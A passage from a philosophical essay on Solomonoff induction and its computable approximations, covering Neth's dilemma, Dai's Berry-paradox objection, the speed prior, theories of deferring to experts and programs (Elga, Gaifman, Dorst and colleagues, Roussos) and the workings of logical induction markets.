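Sterkenburg considers how an agent would use a limit-computable predictor. The agent has to predict the next bit before the estimates have settled, so it needs some way to decide when to stop. It might run all programs for n² steps before predicting bit n. But the estimates and the stopping rule then form a computable predictor, which Putnam's recipe defeats. If the agent's decisions about when to stop follow no computable rule, it can no more compute them than it can compute M. This is the central sceptical argument, and I see no way around it for anyone who wants all of M's guarantees from a predictor that can be run.

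### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, turns the same mathematics against a pair of standard replies. Consider ten 0s in a row. On a natural reference machine, the program for 0s forever is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, it is the other way round, and an agent that uses this machine could expect a 1 next. Defenders answer that the two agents will agree once they have enough data. If someone objects that neither agent can compute its prior, defenders answer that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that nobody can give both answers together:

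1. Two priors are sure to converge if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. The universal distributions for any two reference machines meet this condition, because each dominates the other.
2. An approximation that guides an agent must be computable, since the agent has to work out its probabilities in finite time.
3. It must also be a proper probability distribution, since incoherent credences expose an agent to sets of bets that it is certain to lose overall.
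4. By Putnam's argument, every computable distribution gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence.
5. Different approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they converge.

The uncomputable prior can't guide anyone, so a defender who wants guidance has to use an approximation. That means giving up the guarantee of convergence and accepting that the choice of machine or approximation method may always matter.

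David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the convergence theorem in the first premise. It shows that each agent is certain that their largest disagreement about any event, including events in the distant future, will shrink to zero. The exceptions are confined to a set of sequences to which the agents give probability zero.

When the theorem doesn't apply, two agents can move towards total disagreement as they see the same evidence. Suppose agent B treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while agent A gives half its weight to B's view and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After ten 0s, A gives "0s forever" a probability of 1024/1025, while B still gives it zero. Each further 0 makes A more confident and leaves B's probability unchanged. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out,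 it must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

The agents can partly repair this if each adopts a new prior, with weight 3/4 on its own old prior and 1/4 on the other agent's. By the regret bound, each agent's loss on any data is then at most 0.42 bits more than under its own old prior and at most 2 bits more than under the other's. The new priors give probability zero to the same events, so the convergence theorem applies again. Any finite group of agents that know one another's programs can do this. But they can't include every computable approximation, because by Putnam's argument there is always another sequence that they have missed.

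Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree on which events have probability zero, but objects that this would rule out some computable sequences in advance. The objection is correct, and it matters because M was supposed to be able to learn any computable pattern. I think the dilemma therefore succeeds against the claim that a usable prior can be universal, but it is much weaker against two agents who only want to stop disagreeing.

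A referee put a different objection to Neth. An agent might have M as its prior and use approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities, in which case it doesn't matter whether the approximations converge. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could adopt an uncomputable prior, but he finds it plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. He admits that the answer depends on what makes it true that an agent has a particular prior, which he leaves open. An agent can defer to M without having M as its prior in this sense, because deferring requires only expectations about M's output. If the agent is a machine, its averaged credences are still computable and some sequence still defeats them, but the agent can act on them.

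Defenders of Solomonoff seem not to have answered Neth directly in print. Sterkenburg repeats the dilemma in 2026 without objecting to it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the usual reply that M, though uncomputable, is semi-computable, so computable functions can approximate it increasingly well. This reply holds for M's probabilities for whole strings, but not for the ratios the paper uses to predict the next bit.

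### Approximation as advice

Sterkenburg finds the advice to approximate M, which can't be computed, nearly empty for machine learning, where Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard". For any computable method, someone could choose a reference machine and a set of limits under which that method counts as an approximation to M. Even agent B, which can't learn that a string of 0s will continue, would qualify. Every computable approximation also loses M's universal guarantee, so researchers can't use that guarantee to determine which approximations are better in the short run, which is what they need to know.

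Sterkenburg's doubts about Occam's razor have a similar basis. The usual definition of M feeds the machine fair coin tosses, so shorter programs get more weight. But he cites a theorem that other random sources generate exactly the same class of universal distributions. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, the three-bit input 111 has a weight of 0.729 and the one-bit input 0 has a weight of 0.1. So a distribution in this class need not be described as favouring short programs. Any predictor also favours whatever is short in some suitably chosen code, so "prefer simplicity" rules out no predictor until someone specifies the code.

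Sterkenburg's example is a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the finding is interesting but the comparison adds little. In his view, researchers have found a particular bias and should now ask what kinds of data it suits.

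This is close to what subjective Bayesians have always said about priors. For them, a prior expresses an agent's own assumptions, and no prior is universal or needs to be. Neth points out that his argument creates no new difficulty for them. He quotes Leonard Savage, who accepted that honest people who communicate freely might still disagree, and wrote that this incompleteness "does not distress me". However, a subjective Bayesian can't tell the agent with the gruesome machine that its prior is wrong. Defenders of M wanted to be able to say this, but M's guarantees don't justify it, because the gruesome machine also yields a universal distribution.

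### Short definitions that no program can use

A different objection concerns M itself rather than approximations of it. Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adapts Berry's paradox, in which the nine-word phrase "the smallest number not definable in under eleven words" defines that number. For any distribution P, including M, let x be the first string to which P gives a probability below some tiny threshold. This definition of x is short, so if simple things should have a reasonable prior probability, x should too. But P gives x almost none, so P fails to capture simplicity.

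Dai's threshold is too small to write out in ordinary notation, but the argument also works with 2^-1000. There are 2^1001 strings of 1,001 bits and their probabilities under M add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 2^-1001 or less. The first string below the threshold therefore has at most 1,001 bits. It would fit on a single printed page, but no one knows which string it is.

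One commenter replied that Solomonoff induction wouldn't count Dai's sentence as a description, since nobody can use it to compute x. Dai agreed, but thought a correct version of Occam's razor ought to count it. When another commenter asked why, Dai answered that we can't rule out uncomputable physics, which might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Others suggested assuming there is no such physics, or treating the bits of x as random.

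Dominance means that if a predictor has a 50-bit program, M(x) is at least 2^-50 times the probability that the predictor gives to x. Since M(x) is below 2^-1000, the predictor must give x less than 2^-950. Every computable predictor with a short program therefore has nearly as high a log loss on x as M does, and switching to one of them wouldn't help. If the device also answers other questions, M can learn to rely on it. A commenter gives the example of aliens who seem to know which programs will stop. "Believe the aliens when they say that a program will run forever" is a computable rule for turning their answers into predictions, so M's predictions will come to follow it if it keeps working, even though M contains no program that could replace the aliens.

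Dai's objection counts against treating M as the correct measure of how plausible every hypothesis is, because people can understand and take seriously hypotheses that no program expresses. It doesn't show that any method we could use predicts better than M. Dai also makes the stronger claim that every formal theory of induction will have some gap of this kind. If so, the gap is a reason to be modest about ideal priors in general, and M is just the best-known case.

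### Smaller pools and the speed prior

The most practical reply to the sceptics is to compete with only a limited set of computable predictors. For example, a mixture could include all programs of up to 20 bits, allow each 1,000 steps per prediction, and count any that run over as predicting 0.5. There are about two million such programs, so the mixture needs at most about two billion steps per prediction, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. By the regret bound, the mixture loses at most 20 bits to any 20-bit program in the pool.

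Putnam's recipe still produces a sequence on which the mixture loses at least 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. But by the regret bound, every program in the pool must then lose at least 980 bits on the same sequence. None of the rivals that the mixture promised to match does well there, so the promise stands. The mixture isn't in its own pool, because it uses far more than 1,000 steps, and this is how it avoids the contradiction. (A logical inductor makes a comparable promise about efficient betting strategies.)

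Sterkenburg would answer, correctly, that the choice of pool is itself an inductive assumption. A pool of 20-bit programs won't contain much that a scientist cares about, and a pool of 100-bit programs would have more than 10^30 members. The value of the guarantee depends on which predictors are in the pool, and the agent has to choose them on other grounds.

Diagonal sequences may also be rare in practice. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends earlier proofs that M's predictions fail to converge to the true probabilities on certain sequences, even some that count as typical of the source that generates them. He notes that the sequence in one of his proofs looks as if an adversary had built it to fool M. So he proposes a second standard, "practical optimality", which a method meets if it is not much worse than any other method at a wide range of real tasks. Approximations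 to M might meet this standard where nobody is trying to fool them. The standard is reasonable but informal, and only tests on real tasks, not the theorems about M, could show that a given approximation meets it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, avoids a fixed time limit by basing a program's weight on its running time as well as its length. A program that takes twice as long gets roughly half the weight. In a simplified version, a program p that prints x after t steps contributes 2^(−length of p)/t to the probability of x. This makes the total computable, because a program that has produced no answer after a long run can add little to it. In the miniature machine, the program that never produces an answer keeps a weight of 1/8 forever. Under the simplified speed prior, it could contribute at most 1/8,000 after 1,000 steps, and this limit keeps falling towards zero.

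The usual argument from dominance gives a bound on how much the speed prior loses to a program p that predicts every bit correctly:

regret ≤ length of p + log2 t

Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits. Printing a million bits takes 10^12 steps, so by then the speed prior has lost at most about 140 bits. This is only about 40 bits more than the bound for M, and the agent doesn't need a halting oracle.

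Since the speed prior is computable, Putnam's recipe defeats it too, but only with an enormous amount of computation. On the diagonal sequence, the speed prior loses at least n bits over the first n predictions. By the bound, the program that prints those n bits must therefore run for at least 2^(n − length) steps, where length is the program's length in bits. If the recipe fits into 1,000 bits, it needs at least 2^1000 steps to print the first 2,000 bits, so no physical adversary could carry it out.

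The same calculation applies to the agent. The recipe consists almost entirely of computing the speed prior's predictions and then writing down the less likely bit, so computing the predictions must take about as long as the whole recipe. The speed prior is therefore computable in principle but not in practice, like the 10^100th digit of pi. An agent that wants to use it must either replace it with something that takes less computation or form an expectation about what it would output.

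## Treating the program as an expert

An agent that can't run a program can still form expectations about its output. Bayesian epistemologists have a detailed theory of how such expectations should guide belief, developed for weather forecasters, objective chances and people's own future selves. On the third view, the theory applies to programs too. Someone who expects tomorrow's forecast to give rain a high probability can pack an umbrella before the forecast comes out, without knowing how the forecaster works. Similarly, an agent can assign heads a probability of 0.55 because of what it expects the pi-digit program to print.

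Treating the program as an expert avoids part of the sceptics' argument, because an agent can have opinions about the predictions of the universal distribution M without computing them. But the theory needed corrections even for human experts, and these change what an agent should do while it waits for the program's output.

### Forecasters, chances and future selves

The usual definition of an expert goes back to Haim Gaifman. According to *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020), Gaifman counted a source as an expert for an agent if merely learning the source's probability for a claim makes the agent adopt that probability. An expert function lists the distribution the expert would have in each possible state of the world. For the pi-digit program, the list has two entries, one for each digit, and the agent knows both entries but not which is the actual one.

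Lewis's Principal Principle treats objective chance as an expert. Gallow explains that Lewis stated it for an agent's initial credences, written C0, and allowed for other evidence F:

C0(A | the chance of A is n, and F) = n, for any admissible F

Roughly, evidence is admissible if the agent should still defer after learning it. If an agent defers to the chance of heads on a coin's next toss, the results of earlier tosses are normally admissible, but a video of the next toss is not.

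Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle applies the same idea to an agent's own future credences. An agent's current probability for rain should be 0.25, conditional on its assigning rain a probability of 0.25 tomorrow. If the agent plans to run a program tomorrow and adopt the output, its future credences will be the output, so Reflection and the deference equation impose the same constraint.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses two complaints about Reflection. Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive, but this gives him no reason to be confident now. Joe remembers having sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year, but he shouldn't doubt it today. Bob has reason to distrust his future judgement, while Joe will only have lost some information.

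Elga's answer to Joe's case rests on this difference between judgement and information. His example is a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 5 percent because she doesn't know that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. The cloud-seeder shouldn't adopt her 5 percent, but shouldn't ignore her either. The right probability is the one she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga therefore distinguishes two ways of deferring to an adviser whose distribution is q:

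- outright: C(A | the adviser has q) = q(A)
- given one's extra evidence: C(A | the adviser has q) = q(A | X)

Here X is whatever the agent knows and the adviser doesn't. Elga calls an adviser of the second kind a guru.

An agent that uses a program's output as its prior has to treat the program as a guru, because a prior is what the agent has before any evidence. The agent relies on the program's judgement about how to respond to evidence, but uses its own evidence. Suppose a program outputs a distribution on which two coin tosses always land the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. This distribution gives heads on the second toss a probability of 0.5. If the agent has seen the first toss land heads, it should condition the distribution on this and give heads on the second toss a probability of 1.

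When the agent doesn't know the output, the evidence also changes its expectations about the output. In the original pi-digit example, an agent that sees the first toss land heads raises its credence that the digit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Its credence in heads on the second toss is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

Elga thinks that complete deference is appropriate only in highly idealised cases. He would believe his forecaster if she said it would snow tomorrow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people shouldn't be certain that they can recognise good advisers. The same applies to programs. The deference equation requires the agent to accept q whatever its value, but an agent whose program gave a high probability of raining eggplants would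 be sensible to look for a bug.

### One proposition or the whole distribution

The deference equation is global in Gallow's sense, while the local form supposes only the expert's probability for the proposition in question:

C(A | the expert's probability for A is n) = n

Global deference implies local deference, since the cases in which the expert gives A a probability of n divide into cases in which the expert has some particular distribution with that property. The converse fails in an example of Gaifman's with three possible worlds, in which the expert has the following probabilities:

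| Actual world | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the agent gives each world a probability of 1/3. The expert gives "world 1 or world 2" a probability of 1/2 in worlds 2 and 3 only. Given that one of those two worlds is actual, the agent also gives "world 1 or world 2" a probability of 1/2, as local deference requires. Local deference holds for every other proposition too. But if the agent supposes that the expert has the distribution in the second row, it can infer that world 2 is actual, so its credence in world 2 is 1. The expert's is 1/2, so global deference fails.

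Gaifman's expert belongs to the only family of exceptions that Gallow's theorem allows. An agent can defer locally but not globally only if three or more worlds form a ring in which the expert, at each world, assigns probability one half to that world and one half to the next.

Such experts are also very fragile. Gallow adds a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the three worlds, splitting each into a heads version and a tails version. If world 2 is actual, the expert now gives 1/4 to each version of worlds 2 and 3. The expert gives the proposition "world 1, or world 2 with heads" a probability of 1/4 only when world 2 is actual, so on that supposition local deference requires the agent to give "world 2 with heads" a credence of 1/4. The same argument with tails requires 1/4 for "world 2 with tails". But on the supposition that world 2 is actual, these two credences must add up to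 1, so the agent cannot defer locally to this expert. It would be odd for an expert to stop deserving deference because someone mentioned an irrelevant coin, so Gallow concludes that philosophers can move freely between the local and the global form. This seems right, and it helps when the expert is a program, because an agent can rarely learn a program's whole distribution.

### Modest programs

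Gaifman's expert is also modest, because in each world it gives a probability of only one half to its own distribution being the expert's. Modesty causes a much more serious problem for the deference equation than the gap between the two forms does. Suppose a program prints q, and q gives a probability of only 0.7 to "the program prints q". An agent that learns the output must give this proposition a credence of 1, but the deference equation requires the agent to match q's 0.7. Dorst and colleagues conclude more generally that no one who leaves open that the expert is modest can satisfy the equation, which they call Reflection.

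The pi-digit program avoided this problem because it printed probabilities only for the coin tosses. A program with wider scope may not avoid it. For example, a program that assigns probabilities to the outputs of all programs within a time limit must also assign one to its own output. Unless it can work out what that output will be before it finishes, it will probably give some probability to other outputs. The same problem arises in Humean theories of chance, where the whole pattern of events in the world's history determines the chances. The present chances may then give some probability to a future whose events would have made the present chances different.

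The standard repair, which Dorst and colleagues call New Reflection, lets the agent give q the information it lacks:

C(A | the program outputs q) = q(A | the program outputs q)

In the example above, both sides are 1 when A is "the program prints q", so the contradiction disappears. We would expect New Reflection from Elga's distinction, because when a modest program prints q, the fact that it did so is evidence not already included in q. When q already assigns probability 1 to the program printing q, New Reflection reduces to the old equation.

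However, New Reflection allows deference to programs that are reliably wrong. Suppose a program prints its probability that a remote binary digit of pi is 1. It prints 0.2 if the digit is 1 and 0.8 if the digit is 0. An agent that knows this and has a credence of 0.5 in each digit satisfies New Reflection. Once the agent learns the output, it can infer the digit with certainty, and q also assigns that digit probability 1 once we condition it on the same fact. But the agent would be foolish to act on the program's printed probabilities, since they always favour the wrong digit.

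Dorst and colleagues show that an agent planning to adopt such an output is open to a sure loss. For example:

1. Before the run, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays $1.90 if the digit is 1 and costs 10 cents if it is 0. With a credence of 0.5, the agent expects to gain 90 cents and accepts.
2. After the run, the agent adopts the printed probability, and the bookmaker offers a second bet that costs $2 if the digit is 1 and pays $2 if it is 0.
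3. If the digit is 1, the program has printed 0.2, so the agent accepts the second bet and loses $2. Its total loss is 10 cents.
4. If the digit is 0, the program has printed 0.8, so the agent declines the second bet. It has already lost 10 cents on the first.

The agent could refuse every bet, and each of its decisions is correct given its credences at the time. Its mistake is planning to adopt the printed probabilities. An agent that conditions on the output instead would know the digit and collect its winnings.

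### Letting the program decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a different test of deference, which they call Value. An agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would rather have the option chosen using the expert's probabilities than using its own. The agent keeps its own goals and takes only the probabilities from the expert.

Another program, unlike the reliably wrong one, prints 0.9 if the digit is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The pi-digit coin example used the same numbers, but here they are probabilities for the digit itself. This new example is artificial, since a program that had computed the digit could just print it. With both programs, the agent gives each digit a credence of 0.5.

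| | Modest program worth deferring to | Reliably wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Prints if the digit is 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prints if the digit is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Result of letting it place an even-odds $1 bet | always wins $1 | always loses $1 |
| Its expected squared error about the digit | 0.025 | 0.64 |
| The agent's squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two printed numbers | 0.55 | 0.5 |

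The squared error is the square of the difference between a probability that the digit is 1 and the truth, counted as 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The program in the first column is modest, so the agent can't satisfy the deference equation. But the agent expects the program to be more accurate and would gladly let it bet.

The last row is important for an agent that can't run the program. Averaging the possible outputs, as in the original example, would give 0.55 for the first program in the table, although the agent has no reason to think the digit is more likely to be 1 than 0. Its credence should stay at 0.5. For the reliably wrong program, the average does match the agent's credence. So matching the average is neither necessary nor sufficient for deferring to a modest program. The agent should instead average its own credences given each output:

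C(A) = Σ C(output = q) × C(A | output = q)

This is true of any coherent agent, and the last factor equals q(A) only when the deference equation holds.

Value quantifies over every possible decision, which makes it hard to apply directly. A simpler condition, Simple Trust, says that if the agent learns that the expert's probability for A is at least t, its own should be at least t:

C(A | the expert's probability for A ≥ t) ≥ t

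The words "at least" avoid the problem with modesty. An agent that learns that a program's probability for A is at least 0.9 may learn something that the program's output doesn't take into account, but this extra information should, if anything, make A more likely. For example, if the agent learns that the first program in the table gives "the digit is 1" a probability of at least 0.9, it becomes certain that the digit is 1, so its own probability is 1, which is still at least 0.9.

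A slightly stronger condition, which Dorst called Trust, also covers conditional probabilities. The joint paper refutes his earlier conjecture that Trust is equivalent to Value. In its counterexample, the agent satisfies Trust and gives three possible worlds credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. By the agent's credences, the gamble's expected value is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, but by every distribution that the expert might have, it is at least 0.3. The expert would therefore certainly accept the gamble, although the agent would prefer the expert to decline it.

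The repaired principle, Total Trust, applies to estimates of quantities and not just to probabilities. For any quantity X and any threshold t:

C's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X ≥ t, is ≥ t

In the counterexample, the agent is already certain that the expert's estimate of the gamble is at least 0.3, but its own estimate is −0.26, so Total Trust fails. Dorst and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many possible worlds:

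- The agent totally trusts the expert.
- For any decision, the agent expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities decide as by choosing an option itself.
- The agent expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

A measure of accuracy is reasonable here if every probability distribution gives its own estimate a better expected score than any other fixed estimate. Squared error meets this condition, but the agent must expect the expert to be more accurate on every reasonable measure, not just this one. Dorst and colleagues give examples in which an agent expects an expert to have a smaller squared error and still fails even Simple Trust. So someone who thinks squared error is the only correct measure can't infer from expected accuracy alone that the expert should make the decisions.

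The paper also identifies which experts can be trusted in this way. Each of the expert's possible distributions must be a weighted average of what that distribution would become on learning that it is the expert's and the other possible distributions to which it gives some probability. In the two-digit example, when the first program prints 0.9, learning that this is its output would raise the 0.9 to 1, and the other possible output is 0.2. Since 0.9 lies between 0.2 and 1, it passes. The 0.2 passes in the same way because it lies between 0 and 0.9. When the reliably wrong program prints 0.2, the range is from 0.8 to 1, so it fails.

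The agent's own credences must also be an average of the expert's possible distributions. An agent with a credence of 0.95 that the digit is 1 shouldn't defer to the first program, for instance. It would like to pay 92 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 1, and the program would turn that down whatever it printed. Another consequence is that if the expert is certain of a proposition, it must also be certain that it is certain. A program may print a probability of 1 for some theorem and a lower probability for "this program gives that theorem a probability of 1". No agent that leaves such an output open can totally trust the program on everything. (Logical inductors satisfy a similar principle of trust towards their own later outputs.)

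### Deference on some questions only

Total Trust on every question is a demanding requirement for a program that predicts coin tosses. Dorst and colleagues also consider deference limited to particular questions, which they call "local" in a different sense from Gallow's. For example, an agent might let a weather forecaster decide whether to cancel a picnic, but not whether to throw out last week's bananas.

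*Local Trust*, a LessWrong post based on their paper, gives the example of Alice, who announces one of four probabilities for rain. The agent expects the following:

| Alice's probability for rain | How often she announces it | Agent's credence in rain, given her announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

Before hearing from Alice, the agent gives rain a probability of 0.4. If it learns that her probability is at least 0.75, its own becomes exactly 0.75, so it trusts her about rain. But if it learns that her probability is exactly 0.75, its own rises only to 0.70. Alice may be immodest, meaning completely certain of her own opinions, so modesty doesn't explain the difference. Trusting an immodest expert about everything at once implies matching their probabilities exactly, but trusting them about a single question doesn't.

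Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. An agent that decides alone, with a credence of 0.4 in rain, declines and gets nothing. If it lets Alice decide, she accepts when she is certain of rain, which gains $28, and also when her probability is 0.75. In the second case the agent's own credence would be 0.70, so it expects the bet to lose $2 on average. Delegating is therefore worth 28/15 − 2/3, or $1.20. The agent would do better still to hear Alice's probability and then decide for itself, because it would accept only when she was certain, and would expect to gain about $1.87.

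This describes deference to a program more realistically than the original equation does. An agent can think a program's output is better than its own current opinion for every bet about rain, and still correct the output for a known bias after seeing it. If the agent never sees the output, it should keep its probability at 0.4, even though the average of Alice's possible announcements is about 0.417.

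For a single quantity, Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent trusts an expert exactly when it expects the expert to be more accurate, whatever it thinks of the expert's other opinions. For questions in general, they conjecture that an agent trusts the expert on a question exactly when it prefers the expert's decisions on it. They say it is easy to prove that preferring the expert's decisions implies trust, but they leave the converse open.

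### Roussos's model for limited agents

These principles assume that the agent has prior credences about what the expert might report. Roussos objects that real people usually don't. He imagines someone whose weather app unexpectedly shows a 30 percent chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. This person had never thought about hurricanes in London, let alone about how likely the app was to show exactly 30 percent. But a standard Bayesian, who learns by conditioning on the fact that the app reported this, needs prior credences about both. The deference equation sets many of these credences with one rule, but it still requires the agent to have considered the claim in advance and to know how it bears on everything else.

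Roussos removes the report from the agent's beliefs altogether and treats its content as an outside constraint. He adapts a rule that Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain experiences, such as seeing a piece of cloth by candlelight and coming away 70 percent confident that it is green. The agent first adopts the new probabilities, then adjusts its other beliefs while keeping its conditional credences fixed. If an app gives rain a probability of 0.6, the agent's credence in being late for work becomes:

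new credence in late = C(late | rain) × 0.6 + C(late | no rain) × 0.4

An agent that would be late half the time in rain and a tenth of the time otherwise ends up at 0.34.

The model also handles reports that the deference equation doesn't cover. A doctor tells Eva that her lifetime risk of ovarian cancer is about 23 percent if she has a certain mutation and about 4 percent otherwise. Eva adopts both numbers and keeps her credence of 1 in 1,000 that she has the mutation. Her overall risk is then 0.001 × 0.23 + 0.999 × 0.04, or just over 4 percent. Reports about new possibilities work in a similar way. If someone has considered only rain and sunshine, with a credence of 0.5 in each, and defers to a report that gives a hurricane a probability of 0.3, they can keep the ratio of rain to sunshine and lower each to 0.35.

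Roussos accepts that disagreement between experts remains a problem. An agent that defers to two experts in turn ends up with the second one's opinion, so its beliefs depend on the order in which it consults them. The same would happen to an agent that deferred in turn to the universal distributions for two reference machines.

A more basic difficulty is that Roussos's model describes how an agent should respond to a report, and a program that is too hard to run never produces one. The model saves effort by dropping propositions of the form "the expert reports 0.3", but an agent needs these to average over possible outputs. His approach is still useful when the agent has partial information. Roussos allows imprecise reports, so an agent that can prove that a program's probability for heads lies between 0.2 and 0.9 can adopt that range as a constraint.

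### When the agent is not logically omniscient

Roussos admits in a footnote that his agents are still logically omniscient, even about claims they have only just thought of. He accepts this because the problem is notoriously difficult. The idealisation is tolerable when an agent defers to a weather forecaster, because logic doesn't determine what the forecaster will announce. But a logically omniscient agent that has read a program's code is already certain of its output, so there is no uncertainty for a theory of deference to address.

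Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, reaches a similar point from the theory that rational belief is whatever best pursues accuracy. She distinguishes doubt about which prior is rational from doubt about how to update, what one's evidence is, and what one's own credences are. On the accuracy theory, an ideal agent can't doubt which prior is rational, because it knows the rules that determine that prior and, being logically omniscient, knows which prior they pick out. Carr suggests that this might in the end count against the theory. If the rational prior were the output of a known program, an ideal agent would already know that prior. An agent that can't finish the calculation, though, is normally uncertain about its own prior.

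The theorems about trust can still apply to such an agent, because they need only a finite list of possible worlds with probabilities that add up to 1. The agent can treat each output it can't rule out as a separate world, although all but one of these worlds are logically impossible. The eight cases of the pi-digit coin worked this way, as long as the agent kept them apart from the rest of arithmetic.

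Several other assumptions are harder to meet. The deference equation assumes that an agent that learns q can tell what q(A) is. If the program's output is itself a long program, the agent may know the output exactly and still not know what probability it gives to rain. The theorems also assume that each possible output is a proper probability distribution. M isn't one unless the agent normalises it, and a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims may print inconsistent ones. Dorst and colleagues also restrict their results to finite lists of worlds, while M assigns probabilities to infinitely many strings. An agent could apply the results to a few predictions at a time, as long as it had some idea of which outputs were possible.

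Even an agent that meets all these conditions needs a reason to think that a particular program's output is worth trusting. Elga separates the question of how much to trust an adviser from the question of how to use the adviser's opinion once that is settled. He offers no general answer to the first question, which he considers as large a problem as saying when evidence supports a hypothesis. Total Trust also leaves it open. An agent totally trusts a program if it expects the program's output to be at least as accurate as the agent's own opinions, but the principle doesn't include a justification for expecting this of a program that nobody has run.

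## Trust earned by a record of prediction

People usually trust a weather forecaster because of her past forecasts. They don't need to know how she makes them, only how often it rained when she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. On the fourth view, a computation earns trust in the same way, and its record passes the test if nobody could keep making money by betting against it. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this test into a precise definition. Their logical inductor, which is computable, unlike the universal distribution M, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what programs output, and revises them every day.

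A method of forecasting the outputs of programs can build a record from the programs that finish, even though a program that nobody can run has no record of its own. An agent that relies on a logical inductor therefore trusts one computation, which it could in principle run, to estimate the outputs of many others that it can't.

### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats each sentence of a formal language as a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The sentence may be about prime numbers or about a program's output, such as "this program prints 0.9". Every day the inductor sets a price at which it will buy or sell each share. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3.

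Meanwhile, a slower program called the deductive process prints theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has printed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. It proves what a long-running program outputs only when it reaches the proof that describes the whole run. The inductor should assign a sensible probability to a sentence about that output well before then.

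Traders test the prices. A trader is a program that produces, for each day, a strategy for buying and selling in response to the prices so far, including that day's. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n². The definition doesn't restrict what the trader computes in that time, so a trader could be a one-line rule or a simulation of a reasoner with its own goals.

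A trader's holdings are harder to value than in an ordinary market because many of the shares are in sentences not yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems printed so far and respects the elementary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the holdings a possible value. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

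Suppose the inductor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The theorem appears on day 11. On day 10 the trader has spent $5, all of which it would lose if the sentence were false. On day 11 it owns eleven shares that cost $5.50 and are worth $11 on every remaining labelling, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. It has never risked more than $5, and its gains grow without limit.

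A trader can exploit a market without ever buying shares of a provable sentence. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process prints "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true on every remaining labelling, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this every day. The test therefore also constrains the prices of sentences that the axioms leave open.

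A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and any such market is a logical inductor. The criterion weakens the traditional Dutch book argument, which holds that a rational agent's prices should never allow a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. As Ellery Eells observed in 1990, a bookmaker can arrange such bets just by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only a logically omniscient agent could meet that standard. The logical induction criterion allows some sure losses but rules out unlimited losses to a program that runs quickly and takes a limited risk.

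### How the algorithm sets prices

It isn't obvious that a computable market can meet this criterion, because traders respond to the very prices that are supposed to withstand them. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm takes the following steps:

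1. It adds another trader to the list of those it takes into account, so that every efficient trader is eventually on the list.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget. It includes each trader many times, with larger and larger budgets and smaller and smaller weights.
3. It adds up the weighted orders, as if one large trader had placed them all.
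4. It searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm finds good enough ones by trying fractions one after another.

Suppose there is only one sentence and two traders. After weighting, the first orders 5 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, and the second orders 2.5 × (0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. The orders cancel when p is 0.6, because the first trader then buys half a share and the second sells half a share. The first trader gains 20 cents from the second if the sentence is true and loses 30 cents to the second if it is false, so the combined trader gains nothing either way.

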